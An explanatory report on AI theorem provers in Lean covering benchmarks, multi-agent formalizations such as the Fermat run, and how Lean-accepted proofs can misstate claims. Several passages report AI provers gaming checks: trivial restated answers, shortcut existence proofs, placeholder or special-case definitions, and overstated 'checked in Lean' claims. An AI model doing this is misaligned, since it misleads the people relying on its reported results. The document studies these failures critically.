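New problems are the best test of whether a prover relies on memorized solutions. The 2025 Putnam ended on December 6, and Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the prover had solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and solved the other four over the following days. It can't have learned the first eight from published solutions, since there were none. Eight problems are a small sample, and some may resemble older ones, but the result is strong evidence that memorizing the exact problems doesn't explain most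 of the progress.

Another approach is to disguise familiar material. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, took 68 exercises from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds up arithmetic from its axioms, and replaced names such as "add" with random strings. The models could use only the definitions and earlier theorems in the prompt. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems with the scrambled names. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which reason at length before answering, showed no significant drop, but all five models took longer.

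Li interprets this as a sign that the reasoning models rely on logical structure rather than familiar names. The result is evidence against the crudest form of pattern matching. However, a drop that isn't statistically significant in a test of this size could still be real, and GPT-5's result was fairly close to the threshold (p = 0.09). Scrambled arithmetic has the same structure as ordinary arithmetic, so a model might recognize it without the names. The exercises are also far easier than Putnam problems, so the test can't show whether a model remembers the key idea of a competition solution.

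A more definite limitation is that some problem statements include the answer. In the 2008 problem, a good part of the work is guessing that the functions are x + n and −x + n, and a prover that is given the answer doesn't have to guess. *ProofEvolve* (2026) avoids this by testing only on the Putnam problems whose statements contain no answer.

Hiding the answer creates a different difficulty, because Lean accepts a restatement of the question as an answer. If the task is to find all functions with a certain property, a prover could define its answer as "the set of all functions with that property", and the proof would be trivial, so somebody has to check that the answer is informative.

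The same loophole exists in applied mathematics. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of minimizing ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, where A is a symmetric positive-definite matrix. The useful answer is x = A⁻¹b. If the formal statement is only that a minimum exists, a prover can use a general theorem about continuous functions without finding x. Yang's team found that language models often took such shortcuts, so their benchmark requires the prover to write a formula for x and then prove that it gives the minimum. General-purpose models did better on these tasks than specialized provers, as they did at finding answers to competition problems.

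A benchmark also stops being useful for ranking provers once most of them have nearly completed it. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects. The models solved between 45 and 52 lemmas, and the team concluded that a single run wasn't enough to rank the models that solved 49, 51 and 52. The cost per solved lemma varied much more, from 4 to 53 cents, so price is now more useful than the score for choosing a prover for routine lemmas.

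### Harder benchmarks

Newer benchmarks use more advanced mathematics, and they differ in who writes the statements and how they limit a prover's effort.

| Benchmark | Problems | Who writes the formal statements | Limit on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-eval | Hard theorems, mostly with known proofs | Contributors, with review | None |
| ProofBench | 100 private problems, advanced undergraduate and graduate level | Lean experts | 40 turns |
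| CAM-Bench | 778 textbook exercises in applied mathematics | Language models, with automatic review | 32 attempts for plain models, 8 hours for two agents |
| AutoformBench | 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources | Human experts, with review | $200 |

Anyone can submit problems or solutions to lean-eval, the benchmark and leaderboard on Lean's own website. It should be possible to state each problem with Mathlib's existing definitions and at most about a page of extra setup. The organizer dropped most problems that Aristotle could solve with a single query. A program called comparator automatically checks that each solution proves exactly the given statement from permitted axioms.

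ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the Lean leaderboard with 45 solved problems. By autumn 2026, Axiom's prover led with 264. Its solutions include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and Milnor's theorem that there are "exotic" seven-dimensional spheres, which are the same as the ordinary sphere topologically but not in the sense of calculus. Human mathematicians had already proved both, but formalizing either is far harder than any problem in PutnamBench.

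The jump from 45 to 264 overstates the improvement in provers, because the list of problems was growing at the same time. The leaderboard also isn't a controlled comparison, because participants choose which problems to attempt and can spend as much as they like. A low total can mean a weak prover or a developer who lost interest. The leaderboard is better evidence of what provers can do at their best than of how often they succeed.

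The company Vals AI created ProofBench with a team of Lean experts, and the research group Epoch AI republishes the results. Every model gets the same 100 problems in analysis, algebra, probability, number theory and logic, with tools for searching Mathlib and running code. Unlike PutnamBench's problems, these are private, so developers can't train on them or tune a prover to them. But outsiders also can't check the statements for errors, as Lean users and Logical Intelligence did when they found the faults in PutnamBench. Harmonic's Aristotle has also been tested on ProofBench, but in its own agent, and Epoch AI leaves it off the chart.

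Some benchmarks instead take their theorems from real Lean projects. RLMEval (2025), for example, uses theorems from research-level formalizations. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that success on curated problems doesn't necessarily carry over to such projects.

CAM-Bench covers optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. Textbook exercises in these subjects often depend on notation or an algorithm from earlier in the chapter, so Long's team had language models find the missing context, rewrite each exercise to stand alone, and translate it into Lean. When an exercise contains several theorems, a prover gets credit only if it proves all of them.

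Much of the difficulty lies in writing Lean. The plain models solved between 70% and 84% of the exercises in ordinary language on the first attempt, but the best of them solved under 20% in Lean within 32 attempts. GPT-5.4's score rose from 11.7% to 44.0% when it could work as an agent. On a random sample of 200 exercises, two stronger agents, M2F and Aristotle, solved 143 and 125.

Missing or misused library results contributed to about half of these two agents' failures, and trouble organizing a long proof contributed to more than two-thirds. Many failures had several causes. The statements in CAM-Bench are a possible weakness, because language models did most of the reviewing. When Ospanov's team tested one model's translations of the MiniF2F test problems, an automatic judge accepted 97.5% of them but Lean experts accepted only 62.7%. Long's review process is more elaborate, with several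 rounds and a repair step, but this gap is a reason for people to check at least a sample of the statements.

Of these benchmarks, AutoformBench most resembles the work of formalizing a theory. Arnal and colleagues at Meta took its theorems from 24 advanced courses and books, most of them openly available from MIT, and chose material just beyond what Mathlib covers. Experts with at least a PhD wrote each statement and the definitions it needs in Lean, and other experts reviewed the result. The prover receives the Lean file and the book's proof, and has to build whatever else the proof needs.

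GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the 341 tasks, or 82%, and the other eight models solved between 150 and 211. Tasks that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others. Only one of the 60 tasks that Astra failed was solved by another model, which left 59 that no model solved. The choice of agent affected scores less than the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the simpler agent that Arnal's team used for all nine models.

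About 93% of Astra's solutions use extra lemmas, and 73% introduce new definitions. These additions make up 94% of the code that the final proofs depend on, and the proofs of the required theorems make up the other 6%. The longer Astra's solution to a task, the fewer other models could solve the task.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on the ability to build what Mathlib lacks. The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't fully establish it, because the number of lines in a long solution doesn't show whether it contains general theory missing from Mathlib or one difficult argument split into many small lemmas.

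Giving the models the book's proof made little difference. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the proof and 200 without it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. The models either already knew the proofs from training or could work them out, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In both cases, the benchmark mainly tests how well models turn known mathematics into Lean.

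### Readability, generality and reuse

All of these benchmarks give full marks to any proof that passes the checker. The organizer of lean-eval says the benchmark is not meant to measure whether a prover can write readable or reusable code or follow best practices in Lean. Arnal and colleagues likewise warn that an accepted solution to an AutoformBench task may not be good enough for Mathlib.

This scoring permits long proofs. Aleph's PutnamBench proofs average 924 lines, and the longest has 7,598, although written solutions to these competition problems usually fit on a page or two. Some tests reward a prover for shortening proofs, but a short proof can still depend on a badly chosen definition.

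Generality and reuse are harder to score because they depend on how one piece of code fits with others, and these benchmarks check each problem separately. Suppose two AutoformBench tasks need the same concept, which Mathlib doesn't have. A prover can write a separate, incompatible definition for the special case in each task and still get full marks for both. A mathematician who later needed the general concept would have to start again. Arnal's team suggests that future benchmarks should test whether agents can notice such shared gaps and fill each one with a single definition that works for all the related results.

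## Can provers formalize a whole theory?

A benchmark problem comes with its definitions, and the prover only has to find one proof that Lean accepts. A theory is a body of definitions and theorems that depend on each other, so formalizing one takes much more planning. According to *M2F*, which presents a system for turning long mathematical texts into Lean projects, a project needs well-designed definitions, settled statements of the main lemmas, and stable dependencies before a hard theorem can be proved.

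Even simple definitions can clash. Suppose one agent defines evenness as in the earlier example and another uses remainders:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
def IsEven' (n : Nat) : Prop := n % 2 = 0
```

To apply a theorem about `IsEven` to a number known only to satisfy `IsEven'`, someone must first prove that the two definitions agree. Here the proof takes a line or two, but in advanced number theory the equivalence of two definitions can be a major theorem.

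A definition can also include something that should be proved. If an agent defined a "group of prime order" as a cyclic group with a prime number of elements, the theorem that every group of prime order is cyclic would become trivial. Lean would accept the theorem even though the agent had skipped the real proof. Rammal and colleagues at Meta check their agents' code for such definitions and for theorems proved only in a special case.

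A whole textbook is also too much to formalize in a single agent conversation, so most large projects use many agents. Rammal's team found that when thousands of agents share one code base, they make incompatible design choices, duplicate work, pursue side goals and submit changes that cause failures for other agents. Agents also get worse as their conversations grow, which the team calls "LLM fatigue".

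### From the prime number theorem to 26 textbooks

Human teams coordinate their work with a blueprint, a written plan that divides a proof into small goals and shows how they depend on each other. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich led one such project on the prime number theorem, which says that the number of primes up to x is approximately x/log x. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), he recalls that software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend would volunteer for one goal at a time. Progress was slow until participants at a workshop worked on the remaining goals eight hours a day for five days in a row.

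In September 2025, an AI agent called Gauss proved a stronger form of the theorem in Lean. Lichtman and Han (2025), whose company, Math, Inc., built the agent, report in *Gauss* that this completed a challenge Kontorovich and Terence Tao set in January 2024. The company says Gauss wrote about 25,000 lines of code and 1,100 theorems and definitions in a few weeks. Hales calls this only a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to give the agent more guidance whenever it got stuck. Math, Inc. says that by March 2026 Gauss could formalize the 24-dimensional sphere-packing theorem in two weeks from the original paper alone.

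A single agent can get far in formalizing a textbook. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex formalize James Munkres's standard topology textbook in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant. Whenever the agent had been idle for a minute, a script gave it the same short instruction to keep working. Urban estimates that this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. The subscription cost about $100 for that period, but a tool that tracks the price of the underlying model calls showed a running total above $2,500.

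Urban's agent had trouble when the book's order didn't suit a formal proof. The Tietze extension theorem, in section 35, says roughly that a continuous function on a closed part of a well-behaved space extends to the whole space. Munkres constructs the extension as an infinite sum, which requires facts about uniform convergence. According to the agent's notes, those facts depended on complete metric spaces, which the book defines only in section 43.

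The agent wrote out the terms of the sum one by one instead of proving the general facts first. By the twelfth term, the proof had grown from 865 lines to 5,408 in almost four hours, with almost no progress. The agent then moved the material on uniform limits ahead of section 35 and eventually finished the proof, which has 10,369 lines. The original order hardly bothers a reader who already knows about uniform convergence, but a formal proof can't use a definition that comes later in the file.

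The agent also tended to write placeholder definitions or special cases where the book had a general statement. Urban considers this dangerous because an agent may later forget that a statement was provisional. He added warnings to its instructions and once or twice had it look for them. A follow-up, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), covered all 39 sections of the book in 24 working days and left no gaps. About 83% of the interaction was automated. People intervened mainly to correct recurring problems, such as the agent choosing only the easy goals.

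*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Meta used far more agents, 30,000 in all, to formalize a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics in one week. In May 2026, the group followed this with ATLAS, the Lean library that its AutoformBot framework produced from 26 textbooks.

For each book in ATLAS, one agent reads the text and draws up a graph of tasks. Worker agents take on a task once the tasks it depends on are finished, and other agents review the results before they enter the shared code. When a task fails, another agent records lessons for the next attempt. Meta (2026) lists two typical failures in slides on the project. In a "frontal assault", an agent keeps trying the same proof strategy. In an "infrastructure panic", it gives up as soon as it finds background theory missing.

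ATLAS has over 45,000 definitions and theorems, but its standard for success does not require a complete proof. Rammal's team counts a theorem as formalized even if its proof cites another of the book's theorems that still contains `sorry`. Agents may also assume results that the book states without proof. A theorem in ATLAS may therefore depend on a result that nobody has proved in Lean.

| Project | Lines of code | Time | Who wrote the proofs |
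|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 500,000 | About 20 person-years | People |
| Strong prime number theorem, September 2025 | 25,000 | A few weeks | Gauss, with human guidance |
| Munkres's topology textbook, January 2026 | 160,000 | Six weeks, with 130,000 lines in the last two | One agent |
| Combinatorics textbook, March 2026 | 130,000 | One week | 30,000 agents |
| ATLAS, May 2026 | 500,000 | — | Thousands of agents |
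| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | 13 million | 11 days | Dozens of agents |

The line counts show only the rough scale, because the projects use different proof languages and machine-written proofs are often needlessly long.

### How Prove2Me divides a proof

Meta's agents worked on shared files. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this is hard to scale. When one file changes, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, even if the change affects only a proof. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with each other, so somebody has to review and merge their changes one at a time.

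Prove2Me, the platform behind the Fermat proof, stores statements and proofs separately. Each theorem has a card with a Lean statement, the definitions it needs and a description in ordinary language. An agent submits a proof in its own file, and the platform accepts the proof if it proves exactly the statement on the card, with no `sorry` and no new axioms. To show that a statement is false, an agent can submit a proof of its negation instead. Nobody can edit a published statement, so other agents can safely build on it.

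A proof may also cite cards that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call a proof that cites other cards a proof-sketch and illustrate it with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Huang proved that if we choose more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. For example, any five corners of an ordinary cube include one with at least two neighbours among the five.

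The proof uses a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix with a row and a column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if the two corners are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The proof-sketch relies on three main lemmas about eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors:

- Half of the matrix's 2ⁿ eigenvalues equal √n, and the other half equal −√n.
- If we delete d rows and the matching columns of a symmetric matrix, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least as large as the original matrix's eigenvalue number d + 1, counting from the largest.
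- For any set of corners, the largest eigenvalue of the matching part of the matrix is at most the largest number of neighbours that a corner has within the set.

Choosing 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners means deleting 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows. By the second lemma, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue of the full matrix, which is √n by the first lemma. The third lemma then gives a chosen corner with at least √n chosen neighbours.

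Each lemma has its own card, and an agent can prove it without downloading the rest of the project. Once agents have proved all the lemmas, the platform marks the main theorem as proved. In this project, one agent's sketch relied on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version that added the missing boundary condition, and that version completed the branch.

The descriptions make the cards searchable. The platform tells agents to look for an existing theorem before posting a new one, and it credits them when other proofs use their statements. Without a common version of each lemma, agents might formalize it in incompatible ways.

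People check only the goal, its definitions and a short list of milestone lemmas. To help them, a separate agent translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original text, and a person compares the translation with the original. Agents can add other lemmas freely. A false lemma can waste a lot of work, but it can't make the final theorem wrong, because it can't get a valid proof and any sketch that relies on it stays unfinished.

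Small groups have completed long projects this way. Six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are methods for making repeated choices under uncertainty, in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines of Lean. The project's two subscriptions cost about $400, whereas Meta's formalization of a combinatorics textbook, which was slightly shorter, cost an estimated $100,000. The comparison is misleading because the $400 is a flat subscription price and the $100,000 is based on metered use, and because the bandit project used newer models.

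### The Fermat run

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Claude's formal proof follows the argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor set it out in 1995. It assumes a counterexample with prime exponent p and uses it to construct an elliptic curve, a type of curve given by a cubic equation.

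Wiles's part of the argument shows that this curve is modular, which means that the numbers of solutions to its equation modulo different primes match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then lead to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, so there is no counterexample.

Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this part of the formal proof covers only primes from 17 upwards. An earlier human formalization covers the smaller odd primes, because it proves the theorem for all odd "regular" primes and the first prime that isn't regular is 37.

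Anthropic's first attempts, without Prove2Me, failed because the agents lost track of the project. With Prove2Me, the agents could use the graph of statements to decide what to prove next, even after forgetting earlier work. The separate files made compilation faster, and the searchable descriptions let agents reuse results, which made the proof simpler.

The successful run started in the early hours of 7 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Their later instructions were brief, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", which refers to a geometric object the proof needs. But Claude built on existing human work, using Mathlib and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and the formalization for regular primes.

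The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They finished the case of Mazur's theorem that they needed on the fifth day. Ribet's theorem and the central part of Wiles's argument stayed open until the end because each depended on an unproved statement. At 10 p.m. on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked both results, and then Fermat's Last Theorem, as proved.

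| Measure | Fermat proof |
|---|---|
| Time | 11 days |
| Text written by the model | About 6 billion tokens |
| Theorems | 29,511, plus about 533,000 supporting lemmas |
| Code | About 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard axioms |
| External checkers | Two, comparator and nanoda |

The model wrote about 200,000 tokens for each theorem in the final proof, on average.

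Prove2Me tests each card separately against the statements it cites, so its verdict wasn't yet a check of the whole proof. In principle, two cards could cite each other and both pass. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform the next morning. A day later, it built them as a single Lean project, which would have failed if the final theorem had used a `sorry` or an extra axiom. The two external checkers then accepted the released files.

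### Checking statements and estimating work

Agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before others worked on it. On the last morning of the run, an agent approved a false lemma in one of these reviews. A second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. According to the first agent's report, quoted by Anthropic, the counterexample was found before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

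That evening, another agent objected to a different lemma that Claude had approved. Claude had cancelled a multiplication by r from both sides of an equation between two maps, which isn't always valid. The same mistake is easier to see on a 12-hour clock, where 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 are both 2 o'clock, even though 1 and 7 o'clock are different times. Claude rechecked its argument, saw that the lemma was false and decided to post a correction. Both mistakes got through a review, so a single check by an agent isn't enough for difficult statements.

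Agents also estimated how long each part would take, and some estimates were far too long. On the tenth day, one agent handed another a step in the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which supplies the starting point for Wiles's argument, and estimated that it would take "weeks". The second agent finished in two hours and 16 minutes with a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first try. Claude attributed the speed mostly to an earlier proof that already contained the hard part in a different form.

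The mistaken estimate shows how much a large project can gain from reusing its own results. Claude may also have based its estimate on how long the work would take a person, since it learned about mathematics from human writing.

### Did the platform make the difference?

Anthropic's account doesn't establish that the Prove2Me platform was responsible for the success, although The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes it as the only difference between the failed and successful attempts. Anthropic doesn't say that every attempt used the same model. The successful run also used a new program for managing the agents, and the later agents could reuse code from the failed attempts.

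DAPLab at Columbia concludes more carefully that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model, but even this goes beyond the evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own case studies can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models. Separating the two would require running the same model on the same theorem with and without Prove2Me. That would be very expensive for a proof as large as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a single textbook chapter would be a reasonable test.

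Still, the platform probably helped a great deal, because the graph gave the agents a record of the project outside their own memory. Meta's agents, which ran on an older model, also needed a task graph to work together.

### A theorem or a theory?

The agents' goal was to prove Fermat's Last Theorem as quickly as possible, so they often proved only the special cases they needed. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of the code with the mathematical papers. The 1995 exposition gives several equivalent descriptions of a modular elliptic curve, one of which uses a map from another curve. The Lean definition requires only a modular form with the right coefficients.

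The Lean definition is good enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but a mathematician who wanted the map would need another theorem to connect the two descriptions. Asher's audit didn't find such a theorem in the code, but he used AI agents for the comparison, with a second checking the first, and they could have missed it. The audit found no mathematical errors.

The same is true of the famous theorems along the way. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published with the log, its versions of the theorems of Wiles, Ribet, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell are all restricted, and nobody should cite them as formalizations of the general results. So the agents have built a large part of a theory, including many objects that Mathlib lacked, but around a single application. ATLAS, by contrast, works from textbooks, which aim to lay general foundations, but some of its proofs may depend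 on unfinished ones.

### The comparison with human effort

People wrote the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture at about 25,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, the 13 million lines of the Fermat code would take 520 person-years. Claude saved much less work than that, because the code contains a lot of repetition and boilerplate, and people would have written a much shorter proof.

Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem is a better comparison. Buzzard reports in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that he spent most of 2025 working with several collaborators to define a space of automorphic forms, which generalize modular forms, and to prove that it is finite-dimensional. His five-year, £1 million grant required him only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, whereas Claude proved everything down to the axioms in 11 days.

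But the two projects have different aims. Buzzard's team is formalizing a more modern proof. Mathematicians had known the finite-dimensionality result since the 1960s, so he didn't logically need it, but he worked on it because he wanted Mathlib to include some of the main objects in its proof. The grant also commits him to creating a document that helps people explore the modern proof, which he doubts Anthropic will do. The Fermat run therefore leaves much of his project to be done.

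Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web calculates that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million. Like the earlier estimate of $150,000, which assumed half that price, this covers only the text that Claude wrote. It leaves out the failed attempts and salaries, and it ignores that Anthropic pays less than the list price to run its own model. The total could be above or below £1 million.

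Buzzard says that, mathematically, the proof "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and he says most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, the formalization follows the early literature and adds nothing to it.

He is much more enthusiastic about what the proof shows about autoformalization. If agents can formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days, he expects them to start formalizing new research as people produce it. He also told Anthropic that machine-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", since this proof has many layers that depend on each other.

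Both judgements seem right. Checking a theorem that nobody doubts was a good way to test the method, but the benefit for mathematics will come from checking results that experts are less sure of. In his Xena post, Buzzard mentions papers that rely on results "known to the experts", and the Langlands program, a large area of number theory whose literature he doesn't fully trust. Formalizing these will probably be harder in one respect, because agents will sometimes have to work out whether a missing step is merely unwritten or wrong. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude already had a well-tested argument to follow.

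## When does a proof accepted by Lean settle the claim made for it?

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. But the claim people care about is usually a sentence in a paper or an announcement, and the formal statement may not match it. In a Xena post on 12 November 2026, Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly code written by AI:

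1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can answer most of the last three. The first needs a person who can read Lean and knows the mathematics.

### Does the statement match the claim?

The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the first section is false, so no proof of it compiles and the mistake comes to light. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Here is an example:

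```lean
theorem no_roots (n : ℕ) : n ^ 2 - 5 * n + 6 ≠ 0 := by
  omega
```

Lean can accept a proof that n² − 5n + 6 is never zero when n is a natural number, although a mathematician would read that claim as false because 2 and 3 are both roots. The proof works because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. For n = 2, Lean computes 4 − 10 as 0, then adds 6 to get 6. The whole expression is therefore always at least 6. If n is declared as an integer, subtraction works as usual and no proof will compile.

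Division has a similar trap. Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib defines division by zero to be zero:

```lean
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

Division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defines x/0 as 0 for every real number x. This convention does no harm if people state theorems carefully. Mathlib's theorem that x/x = 1, for instance, requires x to be nonzero. But suppose a paper constructs a network in which fewer than 1% of the links are faulty, and the Lean version requires only a network where the number of faulty links divided by the number of links is below 0.01. A network with no links satisfies the Lean version, because 0/0 = 0.

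A bad definition can make a hard theorem trivial even when the theorem itself looks perfect:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → d % p ≠ 0

theorem all_prime (p : ℕ) : IsPrime p := by
  intro d h1 h2
  rw [Nat.mod_eq_of_lt h2]
  omega

theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨n + 1, by omega, all_prime _, all_prime _⟩
```

The last theorem is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. The definition of a prime should use `p % d`, the remainder when p is divided by d, but it has `d % p` instead. If d is smaller than p, then `d % p` is just d, which isn't zero, so every natural number counts as prime. Someone who reads only the last theorem won't see the mistake.

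Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. A theorem about every number that is both below 5 and above 7 is true because there are no such numbers. In the Lean Community chat archive, Jason Rute mentions contradictory assumptions as one way that AI-written proofs can look believable when they aren't. He considered such cases rare in December 2025.

To check a statement, someone has to read it and every definition it depends on, including those already in Mathlib. It also helps to try to prove a few claims already known to be true or false. With the definition above, Lean would accept a proof that 4 is prime, which would expose the typo.

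Some Lean statements take far longer to read than others. In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, see little room for rigging. By contrast, Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

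Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups is even harder to read. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a list, which includes 26 exceptional groups called the sporadic groups. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of these 26. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code had defined one sporadic group as something else, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition that lets in too many groups, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

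People also overstate what correct Lean code shows. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files on a website whose text and proofs are AI-generated. Thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved, and the auditors listed 20 more for later review. In most of those 20, the file proved an exact result about its own definition, but the web page referred to the real object the definition was meant to represent.

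### OpenAI's 722 papers

The largest test of these questions so far is the set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Four days later, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't systematically tested many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

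His post gives two totals that don't seem to match. He writes that around 45% of the papers, which would be about 325, came with some Lean code, but he then refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since 290 papers would be only 40% of the total. Most likely, the first figure counts papers and the second counts theorems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups, or about two per group, so 325 papers could easily share 290 theorems.

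Earlier reports gave lower totals. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) put the number of Lean-checked papers at 162 on 8 October. Two days later, Leech's team reported complete Lean proofs for 42%. They probably meant 42% of the 372 problems, which is 156, since 42% of the papers would be 303. The total may well have risen since then, because OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

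Of the 290 theorems, around 38 (13%) have Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. His impression is that the company released the papers while some formalizations were incomplete and included whatever Lean code it had.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture from 1960. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is near a point. Lech conjectured that this number can't go down when a ring is enlarged in a certain well-behaved way, called a flat extension. The paper claims a proof with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. But the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is weaker than the full conjecture. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader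 who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper's title would think that Lean had checked the whole conjecture. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, also proves less than the paper claims.

OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence for Lean, because more than half of the papers had no code and all three failed for the same reason.

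A Lean proof can settle a question even if it covers only part of the claimed result. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, so calculus works differently on it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such space, while the six accompanying papers assert that there are infinitely many. One counterexample refutes the conjecture, so the Lean proof settles that question but not whether there are infinitely many such spaces.

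A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Suppose a paper argues that n² + n is always even because n² is always even. The theorem is true, but the argument is wrong. An AI that translates the paper into Lean can replace the argument with a correct one without saying so, and Lean will accept the result. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) collect mismatches between written proofs and their Lean versions. One example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

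Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Their result concerns a machine that has to handle every possible text, so it doesn't rule out accurate translations of ordinary papers. Their examples are more useful for judging current practice. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true even if the paper's argument has errors. But mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's method have to check the written argument separately.

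### Does the code compile?

Rute says that many AI-written proofs fail to compile when someone else tries them. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also requires that the code be a properly set-up Lean project, not a standalone file, and that the build include the file with the main theorem. If the build omits that file, the project can compile without errors even though Lean never checked the proof.

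A proof can also be too large for a mathematician's own computer to check. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox to protect the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

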